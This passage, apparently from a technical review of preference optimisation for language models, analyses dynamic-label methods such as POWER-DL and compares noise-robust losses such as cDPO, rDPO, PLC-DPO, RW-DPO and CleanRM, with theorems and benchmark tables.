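$$\frac{\alpha\, m_{\text{low}}}{\varepsilon}\;\le\;\gamma\;\le\;\tfrac12 e^{-1/4}\,\alpha\, m_{\text{high}}\;\le\;1.$$

The proof also assumes that the training time $T$ is long enough for $\alpha mT$ to be at least 1. The theorem then makes two statements:

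- If $m\le m_{\text{low}}$, the policy's preference stays near its starting value, with $|\sigma(d_T)-\sigma(d_0)|\le|d_T-d_0|\le\varepsilon$.
- If $m\ge m_{\text{high}}$, the policy's preference approaches the annotators', with $(\sigma(d_T)-p)^2\le e^{-\alpha c mT}$. Here $c$ is the smaller of $\sigma(d_0)(1-\sigma(d_0))$ and $p(1-p)$.

Coverage is low when $k$ is at most $\varepsilon$ and high when $k$ is at least about 2.57. If the tolerance $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, a pair at the high threshold has about 257 times as many comparisons as a pair at the low one. The theorem does not cover pairs between the two thresholds, but the equation for the final gap does.

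The low-coverage statement is correct however long training lasts, because the gap can never move more than $k$ from its starting value. This is an advantage over Zhu and colleagues' theorem for iterative data smoothing, which holds only while the labels have barely changed.

The high-coverage statement cannot hold for long training, because its bound shrinks to zero as $T$ grows while the penalty always leaves some bias. In the case with $k=100$, the policy's preference rises towards 0.71 and stays at least 0.023 below the win rate of 0.73. The theorem's bound falls below this error once $\alpha mT$ exceeds about 47. The bias is much larger for a pair that only just qualifies as highly covered. At $k=2.57$, with the same starting point and win rate, training ends at a preference of 0.38, so the policy still favours the response that annotators usually rejected.

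The error arises in the last step of the proof in the paper's appendix. The proof first obtains a bound with two terms, one of which shrinks with training time and the other grows. It then drops the growing term by means of an inequality that is valid when $\alpha mT=1$ but fails as training continues. The equation for the final gap supplies a replacement. When $p$ is below 1, the remaining error is at most

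$$\frac{1}{k}\left|\log\frac{p}{1-p}-d_0\right|,$$

and the gap's distance from its final value shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-\gamma t}$. In the case with $k=100$, this limit is 0.024, close to the actual error.

More data alone does not remove this bias, because $k$ depends on the pair's share of the dataset, not its number of comparisons. With a label step one hundredth of the learning rate, $k$ cannot exceed 100. In the example, the bias therefore stays near 0.023, while the typical chance error in a 73% win rate falls from 0.014 after a thousand comparisons to 0.0044 after ten thousand. To benefit fully from a larger dataset, developers have to lower the label step relative to the learning rate. If the dataset is ten times as large and the label step a tenth as large, the bias after ten thousand comparisons is 0.0024, which is below the chance error. A pair compared once still has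 a $k$ of about 0.1.

### How much differs from iterative data smoothing

Zhu and colleagues' simplified equations move the label towards the prediction $\sigma(d)$ instead of $\bar l$. Under these equations, a policy that began with a preference of 0.20 would drift to 0.50, the only resting point, unless one response had won every comparison. With dynamic labels, the two updates stop at the same moment, so training can settle at many different points, and the starting gap determines which one it reaches.

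The contrast disappears if each comparison has its own label, as in the algorithm that Zhu and colleagues actually run. The average label of a pair starts at $p$ and moves towards $\sigma(d)$, while the gap moves towards the average label. The two again move in a fixed ratio, so in continuous time the final gap satisfies the same equation, $d-d_0=k(p-\sigma(d))$. For an isolated pair, iterative data smoothing with separate labels would therefore protect the initial preference as well as dynamic labels.

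The two methods apply the rule to different models. Zhu and colleagues train a reward model with a new output layer, so its initial scores reflect no useful judgement. POWER-DL trains the policy itself, so pulling the policy toward its starting point preserves what it learned in earlier training.

Rashidinejad and Tian's language-model experiments bring the methods closer still. A preference dataset usually contains each pair only once, so they use the recorded label as the observed preference rate. For the preferred response, $p=1$ and the formula for $\bar l$ reduces to $\sigma(d)$. The update is then

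$$l_{t+1}=(1-\gamma)\,l_t+\gamma\,\sigma(d_t),$$

which is the rule of iterative data smoothing with a smaller label step, 0.1 or 0.3 instead of 0.7.

### What the theorems leave out

No theorem covers POWER-DL as a whole. Theorem 1, the guarantee for POWER, assumes fixed labels. Theorem 2 assumes that each pair is isolated and that the supervised term is switched off. Real pairs share responses, and in a language model they also share parameters, so an update on one pair changes the gaps of others.

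The supervised term can also undo the protection that the labels provide. In the Type II example, it keeps lowering the probability of option 3. The label on option 3's only comparison doesn't prevent this for long, because the label changes to match the policy's preference. With $\eta=0.001$ and a learning rate of 1, option 3's lead over the other options would disappear after roughly 1,500 steps on the full dataset. A smaller $\eta$ only delays this. A joint guarantee would have to limit the training time or change the label rule to account for the supervised term.

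Rashidinejad and Tian describe $\eta$ and $\gamma$ as two settings that trade one type of reward hacking against the other. Developers can raise $\gamma$ if they trust the initial model more than the data, and setting both to zero removes the caution. This is reasonable practical advice, but developers still have to choose the values by tuning.

When every pair occurs once, each has $m = 1/N$. In a language model, the labels can still separate well-supported preferences from isolated ones through the shared parameters. If many similar comparisons teach the model to predict a preference, $\sigma(d)$ rises and the label stays high. Without such support, $\sigma(d)$ stays near its initial value and the label falls towards that value. How well this works depends on how the model generalises, which neither theorem addresses.

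### Details of the implementation

The published pseudocode differs from the derivation in two ways. It starts every label at 0 instead of 1. This is almost certainly a misprint, because training would begin with all the preferences reversed. It also omits the coefficient $\beta$ from the label update. Let $g$ be the gap in average log probability per token, plus POWER's length margin. The preference probability in the loss is $\sigma(\beta g)$, but the pseudocode moves the label towards $\sigma(g)$. With $\beta=10$ and $g=0.2$, these values are 0.88 and 0.55.

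Because of this omission, the label no longer moves towards the value that stops the update. For an isolated pair with any $\beta$ above 1 and no supervised term, the only resting point is $g=0$, so the policy would eventually lose its initial preference, as it does in Zhu and colleagues' simplified equations. The selected values of $\beta$ in the four main experiments were 1, 2, 10 and 20. If the code follows the pseudocode, only the experiment with $\beta=1$ used the rule that the theorem covers.

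How often the labels change also matters. The pseudocode updates every label at every training step, which would require evaluating the whole dataset each time. At $\gamma=0.1$, the labels would also come close to the predictions within a few dozen steps, and learning from preferences would nearly stop. Updating once per epoch is more plausible, but the labels would then change little because the selected runs lasted only two to five epochs. In a two-epoch run with $\gamma=0.1$, every label in the second epoch would be at least 0.9.

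### Benchmark results

The main tests used Llama-3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, in four settings. Two used existing datasets of responses from other sources: HelpSteer2, with about 7,000 comparisons derived from helpfulness ratings, and UltraFeedback, with about 61,000. The other two started from the instruction-tuned version of the model and used its own responses to the same prompts. The model generated ten responses to each HelpSteer2 prompt and five to each UltraFeedback prompt, and the responses that a reward model scored highest and lowest formed a pair.

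The table shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 and win rates on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests. GPT-4 judged both, so the scores measure its preferences rather than people's. The best-rival column excludes DPO but includes SPPO, a self-play method, and cDPO, which is DPO with fixed soft labels.

| Setting | Benchmark | Initial model | DPO | Best other rival | POWER | POWER-DL |
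|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, existing responses | AlpacaEval | 8.0 | 18.5 | 26.2 (SPPO) | 29.6 | 31.5 |
| | Arena-Hard | 2.4 | 10.0 | 13.7 (SimPO) | 19.0 | 21.5 |
| HelpSteer2, own responses | AlpacaEval | 33.4 | 40.9 | 43.2 (SimPO) | 43.5 | 47.2 |
| | Arena-Hard | 23.0 | 29.6 | 35.8 (χPO) | 31.5 | 34.8 |
| UltraFeedback, existing responses | AlpacaEval | 4.8 | 22.5 | 24.4 (SimPO) | 23.7 | 27.0 |
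| | Arena-Hard | 2.0 | 13.3 | 16.4 (SimPO) | 16.0 | 17.3 |
| UltraFeedback, own responses | AlpacaEval | 33.4 | 44.2 | 46.0 (DPO+SFT) | 46.9 | 49.0 |
| | Arena-Hard | 23.0 | 38.4 | 39.5 (cDPO) | 38.0 | 41.5 |

POWER-DL's largest gains over DPO were 13.0 points on AlpacaEval and 11.5 on Arena-Hard, both in the HelpSteer2 setting with existing responses. Dynamic labels contributed only 2.0 of those 13.0 points, and POWER contributed the rest. In the other three settings, the labels contributed 3.6 of 6.3 points, 3.3 of 4.5 and 2.0 of 4.8 on AlpacaEval. On Arena-Hard, they added between 1.3 and 3.5 points.

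Chance could account for much of each difference. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of about 1.5 points, and the tables report only one score per method. However, POWER-DL scored higher than POWER in all four settings on both benchmarks, and also on AlpacaEval's unadjusted win rate. In further tests on another language model, Mistral-7B, it scored higher in 11 of 12 comparisons, with gains of 0.1 to 4.4 points in the length-adjusted rate.

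Part of POWER-DL's advantage may come from tuning. Rashidinejad and Tian searched 16 combinations of $\beta$, $\eta$ and $\gamma$ for POWER-DL but only five values of $\beta$ for DPO, in addition to the learning rate and the number of epochs. SimPO also had 16 combinations, so the difference in tuning affects the comparison with DPO more than the one with SimPO. In the HelpSteer2 setting with existing responses, the length-adjusted win rate was not very sensitive to POWER-DL's settings.

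The results also don't show that dynamic labels work for the reason given in the theory. If their main benefit were protection from poor coverage, they should help most when the responses came from other sources. They added less in those settings than when the model supplied its own responses, with average gains of 2.6 versus 2.8 points on AlpacaEval and 1.9 versus 3.4 on Arena-Hard. The reward model that labelled the model's own responses always marked the one with the higher score as preferred, so its labels had none of the random variation that dynamic labels are supposed to counter.

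Softening the labels may help in other ways, for instance by making the model less confident. Fixed soft labels changed DPO's length-adjusted win rate by between −1.5 and +1.4 points, less than the gain POWER got from dynamic labels. But the paper doesn't test POWER with fixed soft labels, which would show whether the labels need to be dynamic.

### Where other methods scored higher

Other methods beat POWER-DL on some measures. χPO scored one point higher on Arena-Hard in the HelpSteer2 setting that used the model's own responses. In the corresponding UltraFeedback setting, five methods had a higher unadjusted AlpacaEval win rate than POWER-DL's 43.8%. The highest was 45.6%, from ROPO, a DPO variant designed for noisy labels. Adjusting for length reverses that order, so the ranking depends partly on how much weight a reader gives to long answers.

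On MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions that GPT-4 grades out of ten, the methods scored nearly the same. With existing responses, POWER-DL scored 6.0 and 7.1, which were the best or joint best results. With the model's own responses, it scored 8.2 in both settings, slightly below the initial model's 8.3.

Rashidinejad and Tian also split the UltraFeedback prompts into three parts and used the updated model to generate new responses for each part. After the third round, POWER-DL had a length-adjusted win rate of 46.6%, compared with 42.4% for DPO and 42.0% for SimPO. The extra rounds did not improve POWER-DL's win rate, which was 49.0% after training once on all the prompts. On Arena-Hard, POWER-DL scored 42.1% after three rounds, slightly above the 41.5% from training once. This test did not include POWER with fixed labels, so it cannot be used to measure what the dynamic labels contributed.

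### Mathematics, instructions and truthfulness

Preference training can make a model worse at tasks that the comparisons do not cover, so Rashidinejad and Tian tested the models on eight other benchmarks. The results varied most on GSM8K, IFEval (which checks whether a response follows explicit instructions) and TruthfulQA (which tests for common misconceptions). Each cell gives the scores of the initial model, POWER and POWER-DL, in that order.

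| Setting | GSM8K | IFEval | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, existing responses | 37.1 / 35.3 / 36.5 | 33.6 / 40.1 / 40.3 | 49.5 / 61.0 / 61.0 |
| HelpSteer2, own responses | 75.3 / 76.6 / 76.3 | 54.4 / 52.5 / 53.5 | 51.7 / 53.1 / 53.1 |
| UltraFeedback, existing responses | 47.3 / 46.3 / 54.4 | 38.1 / 53.7 / 49.9 | 52.1 / 59.8 / 64.8 |
| UltraFeedback, own responses | 75.3 / 75.7 / 76.2 | 54.4 / 54.6 / 55.6 | 51.7 / 59.1 / 59.5 |

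POWER-DL avoided the large drops in mathematics scores seen with some other methods. In the HelpSteer2 setting with existing responses, the GSM8K score fell by 13.7 points with SimPO and 21.5 with ORPO, neither of which uses a reference model, but by only 0.6 with POWER-DL. However, several methods improved mathematics in that setting, including CPO, a relative of DPO that leaves out the initial model, which gained 7.1 points.

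The paper's largest claimed gains for POWER-DL, about 7 points on GSM8K, 12 on IFEval and 13 on TruthfulQA, are doubtful. All three come from the table for the UltraFeedback setting with existing responses, where the POWER-DL and ROPO rows are identical in every column. Two separately trained models would almost never match on eight benchmarks to one decimal place, so at least one row is probably a copying error.

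In the other three settings, dynamic labels changed POWER's score on these three benchmarks by between −0.3 and +1.2 points. The large TruthfulQA gains in two of those settings were already present with fixed labels. In every setting, POWER-DL's average over all eight benchmarks was above the initial model's but below another method's.

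## Correcting labels that are wrong

Iterative data smoothing and dynamic labels soften a label when few comparisons support it, whether or not the label is correct. Other methods deal with recording errors, such as a click on the wrong button. Some of these correct for the average error rate, while others try to find individual wrong labels and discard or reverse them.

### Mistakes and ordinary disagreement

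When the reward gap between two responses is 1, 27% of correctly recorded preferences still favour the worse response, and their frequency shows how large the gap is. If a cleaning procedure mistakes half of these records for errors and reverses them, the better response's win rate rises from 73% to 87%, and the fitted gap rises from 1 to 1.86. With a KL coefficient of 1 and two responses that start out equally likely, the policy then makes the better response 6.4 times as likely as the other, whereas the true gap would make it only 2.7 times as likely. If the procedure reverses all of these records, the fitted gap is infinite.

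Suppose errors flip each label with probability $\varepsilon$, and the true reward gap is $d$. The odds that a label favouring the worse response is a mistake are

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\,e^{d}.$$

With a flip rate of 10% and a gap of one, only 23% of such labels are mistakes, so reversing them all would corrupt more than three correct labels for every one it fixed. Such a label is more likely to be wrong than right only when the gap exceeds $\log 9$, or about 2.2. At a gap of five, 94% of them are mistakes.

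Published estimates of label noise can include ordinary disagreement as well as wrong labels. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* uses Cleanlab, a tool that flags labels when a model's predictions contradict them. Cleanlab flagged 1.4% of the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, 6.1% in UltraFeedback and 39% in HH-RLHF. Ordinary disagreement alone could produce the 39% rate if the typical reward gap between two responses were about 0.45.

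### Two losses for a known flip rate

Let $\Delta$ be the fitted reward gap in favour of the recorded winner, which in DPO is the gap in implicit reward. If every label has the same probability $\varepsilon$ of being flipped, the probability of the recorded label is $(1-\varepsilon)\sigma(\Delta)+\varepsilon\sigma(-\Delta)$. Minimising the negative logarithm of this probability gives the exact maximum-likelihood solution.

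Conservative DPO, or cDPO, which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, instead replaces every label of 1 with $1-\varepsilon$:

$$-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(\Delta)-\varepsilon\log\sigma(-\Delta).$$

Robust DPO, or rDPO, which Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan introduced in 2024, subtracts the loss for the reversed label:

$$\frac{-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(\Delta)+\varepsilon\log\sigma(-\Delta)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

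Write $\ell_+$ for the ordinary loss with the correct label and $\ell_-$ for the loss with its reverse. Averaged over random flips, the rDPO loss is

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\ell_+-\varepsilon\ell_-}{1-2\varepsilon}+\varepsilon\,\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\ell_--\varepsilon\ell_+}{1-2\varepsilon}=\ell_+.$$

The terms with $\ell_-$ cancel, so the loss equals, on average, the loss with correct labels, which is why rDPO is called unbiased.

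The table shows the fitted gap at a flip rate of 10%. The middle column assumes a true gap of one and unlimited comparisons of the same pair.

| Loss | Unlimited comparisons | One comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.78 | Unlimited |
| cDPO | 0.61 | 2.2 |
| rDPO | 1.00 | Unlimited |
| Exact likelihood | 1.00 | Unlimited |

Flipped labels make the gap look smaller than it is, and cDPO shrinks it further. With plentiful data, only rDPO and the exact likelihood recover the true gap. But on a single comparison, cDPO is the only one of the four methods that gives a finite gap. Its loss is lowest at $\Delta = \log 9$, where $\sigma(\Delta)=0.9$.

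In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) report simulations that match the middle column. They fitted rewards with 10 or 50 features to 2,000 or 8,000 comparisons and measured the error as a fraction of the size of the true reward weights. With 10% of labels flipped at random, the error was 0.36 for ordinary DPO, 0.44 for cDPO and 0.22 for rDPO. With no flips, rDPO's error was 0.45 because it still assumed a positive flip rate, while ordinary DPO's was 0.16.

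### How the unbiased loss makes thin data worse

The slope of the rDPO loss shows what happens to a pair that annotators compared once. Training pushes the gap up with a force of

$$1-\sigma(\Delta)+\frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

Under ordinary DPO, the gradient widens the gap $\Delta$ with a force of $1-\sigma(\Delta)$, which shrinks as the gap grows. rDPO adds a constant to this force, equal to 0.125 at a flip rate of 10%. If training adjusts only this gap, in steps of size one, the gap after 1,000 steps is about 7 under ordinary DPO and about 127 under rDPO.

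Repeated comparisons do not always solve the problem. If a response wins a recorded share $q$ of its comparisons, rDPO moves the predicted probability towards

$$\frac{q-\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

This target is at least 1 whenever $q$ is at least $1-\varepsilon$, and the fitted gap then grows without limit. Suppose the true gap is 2, the flip rate is 10%, and annotators compare the pair ten times. The better response wins at least nine of the ten recorded comparisons in 39% of datasets, and rDPO's fitted gap then grows without limit. With ordinary DPO, this happens only when the better response wins all ten, which occurs in 11% of datasets.

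The exact likelihood has the same target as rDPO but is less dangerous, because its gradient fades when the gap between the two responses' scores is large. It also reduces the influence of labels that the model strongly contradicts. If the model scores the recorded loser five units above the recorded winner, the label's gradient is 5% of what it would be under ordinary DPO.

cDPO limits the damage from an unlucky comparison but does not repair it. In the three-option problem, where option 3 won its only comparison by luck, cDPO still ranks it 2.2 units above option 1.

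### Sparse and adversarial corruption

A flip rate describes errors that strike at random. Bukharin and colleagues (2024) assume instead that an unknown minority of comparisons is corrupt. Their method, R3M, gives every comparison $i$ its own adjustment $\delta_i$ and charges for its size:

$$\min_{r,\,\delta}\;\sum_i\Big\{-\log\sigma(\Delta_i+\delta_i)+\lambda|\delta_i|\Big\}.$$

If the model's prediction matches the label, the best adjustment $\delta_i$ is usually zero. If the prediction strongly contradicts the label, a positive $\delta_i$ accounts for the mismatch without changing the reward. Solving for the best $\delta_i$ shows that this caps each comparison's influence on the reward at $\lambda$.

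The cap also applies to correct records that favour the worse response. Suppose option 1 beats option 2 in 731 of 1,000 comparisons and $\lambda$ is 0.5. The 269 comparisons that option 2 won have too little force, so the fitted gap is 1.49 instead of 1. On a single comparison, the gap still grows without limit because the cap changes the force only while the gap is small or negative.

Luo and colleagues point out that R3M's guarantee requires the number of corrupt comparisons to grow more slowly than the dataset. The share of wrong labels would then have to approach zero as developers collect more data, which is unlikely if the same people keep annotating in the same way.

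*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal et al., 2024) considers an adversary who can alter a fixed fraction of the comparisons. Its method builds a set of plausible rewards that allows for the corruption, then chooses a policy pessimistically over that set. The guarantees include a term that depends on the corrupted fraction and that more data cannot remove. For example, an adversary who flips 5% of all comparisons, choosing ones that option 1 won, can lower option 1's win rate from 73% to 68% and the fitted gap from 1 to 0.76, however large the dataset is. Coverage also matters, because the same adversary can decide the result of a rarely compared pair by changing a single label.

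### PLC-DPO

Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, published in August, try to correct each label separately. They treat every comparison as clean, flipped or tied, where a tie means that neither response is clearly better. The evidence is the policy's implicit reward gap in favour of the recorded winner, which they call the margin $m$. They subtract a running average from the margin and divide by its running standard deviation, which gives a score $z$. The three cases then receive weights proportional to

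$$\pi_{\text{clean}}\,e^{z/\tau_{\text{dir}}},\qquad \pi_{\text{flip}}\,e^{-z/\tau_{\text{dir}}},\qquad \pi_{\text{tie}}\,e^{-|z|/\tau_{\text{tie}}},$$

where each $\pi$ is a fixed starting weight. In the main experiments, $\tau_{\text{dir}}$ is 0.55 and $\tau_{\text{tie}}$ is 1.15.

The clean case uses the ordinary DPO loss, and the flipped case uses the DPO loss with the label reversed. The loss for a tie is $\log(1+e^{|m|})$, which is lowest when the margin $m$ is zero. PLC-DPO takes a weighted average of the three losses, then mixes this corrected loss with the ordinary DPO loss. The corrected loss makes up more of the mix when one case dominates, up to 85%. Correction starts only after the first 7% of training because early margins are not very informative.

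Because PLC-DPO subtracts the average margin, it can reverse a label even when the policy ranks the pair the same way as the label. Suppose the average margin is 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and one pair has a margin of 0.1. The policy still ranks this pair as labelled, but the margin is one standard deviation below average, so $z$ is −1. With equal starting weights, the flipped case would get 91% of the weight.

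Cho and colleagues compared the method with DPO trained on the same data. The reward model Skywork-Reward-V2 judged the responses. The table shows average win rates over 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark. ROPO weights comparisons differently within a fixed budget, so it can discard a suspicious label but not reverse it.

| Training data | rDPO | ROPO | PLC-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 45.4 | 59.6 | 60.7 |
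| HH-Golden | 78.9 | 39.0 | 74.3 |
| Nectar-60k | 49.2 | 34.6 | 50.6 |
| ORPO-mix-40k | 48.1 | 48.9 | 50.2 |
| All 57 combinations | 55.5 | 46.7 | 60.5 |

The rDPO column may not refer to the unbiased loss, because the paper that Cho and colleagues cite for this baseline is about controlling response length, and its method has a similar name.

PLC-DPO had the best overall average, but it scored below the rDPO baseline on HH-Golden and hardly improved on DPO on the last two datasets. Its lowest result was 41.2%, on MT-Bench after training on Nectar-60k. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on UltraFeedback, it also scored below plain DPO on two of seven benchmarks. When Cho and colleagues repeated the UltraFeedback training with three random seeds, ROPO scored slightly higher than PLC-DPO on that dataset's own test prompts (55.8% against 54.8%).

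They then flipped 5%, 10%, 20% or 30% of the UltraFeedback labels and compared each policy with DPO trained on the original labels. On the Vicuna benchmark, PLC-DPO won between 62% and 71% of comparisons and ROPO won between 55% and 65%. Vicuna has only 80 prompts, so chance could move each figure by about 11 points. On the other two datasets, Nectar-60k and ORPO-mix-40k, PLC-DPO's lead over DPO trained on the same flipped labels grew with the flip rate. With 30% of labels flipped, PLC-DPO won 72.3% on Nectar-60k and 69.5% on ORPO-mix-40k. With 20% flipped, ROPO tied with PLC-DPO on Nectar-60k and beat it on ORPO-mix-40k, by 62.0% to 60.5%.

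Reversing labels helped more than treating pairs as ties. The full method averaged 59.0% across four benchmarks, compared with 51.6% without reversal and 57.6% without ties. Removing both the delay and the confidence rule lowered the average to 48.9%, below plain DPO, so correcting labels too early and without a confidence rule can be worse than not correcting them.

### RW-DPO

Luo and colleagues published RW-DPO in October 2026. It gives each comparison a reliability weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1 and models the probability of the recorded label as

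$$w_i\,\sigma(\Delta_i)+(1-w_i)\,\sigma(-\Delta_i).$$

This is the exact likelihood from above with a separate flip rate for each label. A weight of 1 gives ordinary DPO, a weight of 0.5 removes the comparison's influence, and a weight of 0 reverses the label.

With so many free weights, the model could fit any dataset. Reversing all the labels and replacing every $w_i$ with $1-w_i$ leaves the likelihood unchanged, so it is impossible to tell from the data alone whether most labels are right or most are wrong. RW-DPO therefore starts from ordinary DPO and adds a penalty for lowering a weight. The penalty stops growing below a certain weight, so the penalty for a complete reversal is finite.

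Training alternates between updating the policy and updating the weights. The weight update divides each margin by a robust estimate of the standard deviation but, unlike PLC-DPO, does not subtract the average. A label keeps its full weight unless the policy contradicts it by more than a chosen cut-off, which was 0.85 standard deviations in the language-model experiments. A label that the policy contradicts by two standard deviations ends up with a weight of about 0.64.

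In these experiments, RW-DPO reduced the influence of suspicious labels but never reversed them, because the chosen settings gave even the most strongly contradicted label a weight of at least 0.54.

Luo and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on about 20,000 UltraFeedback comparisons for two epochs. They flipped up to 30% of the labels at random and gave cDPO and rDPO the true flip rate. The table shows win rates against DPO trained on the original labels, averaged over three seeds and judged by Skywork-Reward-V2.

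| Method | No flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| cDPO | – | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 |
| rDPO | – | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| RW-DPO | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |

RW-DPO was slightly behind PLC-DPO at every rate except 30%, where its results varied by 2.9 points between seeds. The two methods are indistinguishable on this measure. Both ranked held-out comparisons less accurately than DPO, averaging 62% to 63% against 65%. cDPO had the highest accuracy, 66%, but the lowest win rate, so ranking existing responses accurately did not lead to generating better ones.

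At flip rates of 10%, 20% and 30%, flipped labels received 26%, 43% and 51% of RW-DPO's total correction, but only 10%, 20% and 30% of PLC-DPO's, the same as if PLC-DPO had chosen labels at random. Yet PLC-DPO's policies were just as good, and both methods also beat DPO when no labels were flipped. Much of the benefit must therefore come from something other than finding wrong labels. Perhaps both methods stop the policy from fitting its hardest comparisons too closely.

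In the simulations, RW-DPO had the lowest average error, but it did not have the lowest error in every setting. With 10% random flips, its error was 0.227, compared with 0.212 for the exact likelihood and 0.219 for rDPO. When flips occurred only in pairs with a reward gap of at least 3.5, RW-DPO found 95% of them, and 91% of the labels it flagged were wrong. In the language model, it found about 30% of the flips, and between 50% and 76% of the labels it flagged were correct.

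### Discarding labels that contradict similar responses

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* introduced SelectiveRM in May 2026. It trains a reward model on good-or-bad labels for single responses, not on comparisons. Optimal transport is a way of matching two sets of points at the lowest total cost. Here one set contains the recorded labels and the other the model's predictions. Matching the label $r_i$ of response $i$ to the prediction $\hat r_j$ for response $j$ costs

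$$\|z_i-z_j\|^2+\ell(r_i,\hat r_j),$$

where $z$ is a fixed numerical representation of the prompt and response, and $\ell$ measures how far the label is from the prediction. A cheap match needs similar responses and a prediction close to the label.

The method matches only a fraction $\kappa$ of the data and leaves out the part that is hardest to match. Suppose nine of ten nearly identical answers have the label "good" and one has the label "bad". The model predicts a high score for all ten, so the "bad" label has no close match and the method drops it first. But an isolated response has no similar responses whose labels could expose an error. Once the model has fitted the isolated response's label, that label can match the model's prediction exactly, so the method keeps it even if it is wrong.

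A theorem bounds the error on the true labels by the matching cost plus the remaining noise. The bound covers only the responses that the method keeps, so it gives no guarantee for the kinds of response the method tends to discard. Developers would also have to estimate the noise rate, because the best $\kappa$ is close to one minus that rate.

SelectiveRM raised the share of variation in the true labels that the reward model explained, from 9% to 31% on HelpSteer and from 64% to 77% on PKU-SafeRLHF. It had the lowest squared error on all three datasets tested, but its average absolute error on HelpSteer was 0.087, compared with 0.077 for ILDE, a method that smooths labels. According to the paper, SelectiveRM may fail when errors follow a systematic pattern, because the wrong labels then agree with one another.

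### CleanRM

Labelling errors are rarely equally common across responses. Annotators may misjudge a long technical answer more often than a short factual one. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, October 2026) therefore lets the flip rates depend on the response $x$. A true label of 1 appears as 0 with probability $\mu(x)$, and a true label of 0 appears as 1 with probability $\nu(x)$.

Noisy labels alone are generally not enough to estimate such rates. If every pair had the same flip rate $\varepsilon$, no response could have a recorded win rate above $1-\varepsilon$, and a large enough dataset would show that ceiling. There is no common ceiling when the rate varies between pairs, so a recorded win rate of 68% could mean a gap of 1 with 10% flips or a gap of 0.78 with none. One earlier method, FA-DPO, predicts the flip probability from features of the comparison, but it is reliable only if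 its model of the errors is correct.

CleanRM uses a small set of labels that developers have checked. One network predicts $\mu$ and $\nu$ for each response, and these predictions turn the recorded label $r$ into an estimate of the true one:

$$\frac{r-\nu(x)}{1-\mu(x)-\nu(x)}.$$

Training adjusts the network until the estimated labels match those of similar responses in the checked set, using optimal transport to measure the difference. A second network then learns the reward from a corrected loss. For a recorded label of 1, it is

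$$\frac{(1-\nu)\,\ell(1)-\mu\,\ell(0)}{1-\mu-\nu},$$

where $\ell(1)$ and $\ell(0)$ are the ordinary losses for the two labels. If both rates equal $\varepsilon$, this has the same form as rDPO.

Pan and colleagues prove that the loss is unbiased if the rates are exactly right. But like rDPO, it has difficulty when there is little data, and it gives the largest weights to the least reliable labels. If both rates are 0.4, the recorded label has a weight of 3 and its reverse a weight of −2. A small error in the estimated rates then has a large effect.

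The main tests used 5% of the training data as checked labels. The label errors depended by design on another reward model's predictions, a pattern that CleanRM's estimator is well suited to learn. The table shows the share of variation in the true labels that each reward model explained. A negative value means the model did worse than predicting the average label every time. TrainRef is a competing method that also uses checked labels.

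| Method | Uses checked labels | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | No | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| SelectiveRM | No | 0.286 | 0.458 | 0.769 |
| TrainRef | Yes | 0.291 | 0.470 | 0.771 |
| CleanRM | Yes | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

CleanRM scored only 0.100 on HelpSteer when it used one common flip rate instead of separate ones, so the separate rates mattered a great deal in this test. Other methods had lower average absolute error than CleanRM on all three datasets. On HelpSteer, the best of them had an error of 0.076, against 0.163 for CleanRM. CleanRM's score changed little in further tests on UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF with flip rates from 5% to 20%.

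Policies trained against CleanRM's rewards were also safer. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.794 for safety with CleanRM, 0.749 with TrainRef and 0.665 without correction. But Pan and colleagues trained for only 20 update steps, partly to avoid overoptimisation, so the test doesn't show whether the corrected reward would withstand longer optimisation.

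CleanRM also treats some legitimate disagreement as error. In one example, Pan and colleagues compare a response that offers practical help with one that offers sympathy. They assume that the practical response is truly better, so the label of an annotator who values sympathy more counts as noise.

### Can a model check its own labels?

PLC-DPO and RW-DPO assess labels using the margins of a policy trained on those same labels. The self-confirmation objection is that if the policy has learned a mistake, its margins will match the wrong labels and conflict with the correct ones, so correction will strengthen the mistake.

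Cho and colleagues flipped 20% of the labels and checked whether PLC-DPO gave those pairs a higher flip weight, which is the weight it puts on a label having been flipped. The AUROC was 0.731. This is the probability that a random flipped pair has a higher flip weight than a random unflipped one, and guessing would give 0.5. Extending the initial period of ordinary DPO from 7% to 30% of training hardly changed the AUROC, so early mistakes did not seem to accumulate.

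An AUROC of 0.731 still leaves many errors when most labels are right. The average flip weight was 0.473 for flipped pairs and 0.197 for unflipped pairs. But there were four times as many unflipped pairs, so they received 62% of the total flip weight. A few of their labels may have been wrong to begin with, but most of the weight probably fell on correct labels.

The result was much worse when Cho and colleagues flipped the labels of hard pairs. The AUROC was 0.29 with 5% flips, 0.37 with 10%, 0.49 with 20% and 0.59 with 30%. At the two lowest rates, PLC-DPO tended to rank unflipped labels as more suspect than flipped ones, as the objection predicts.

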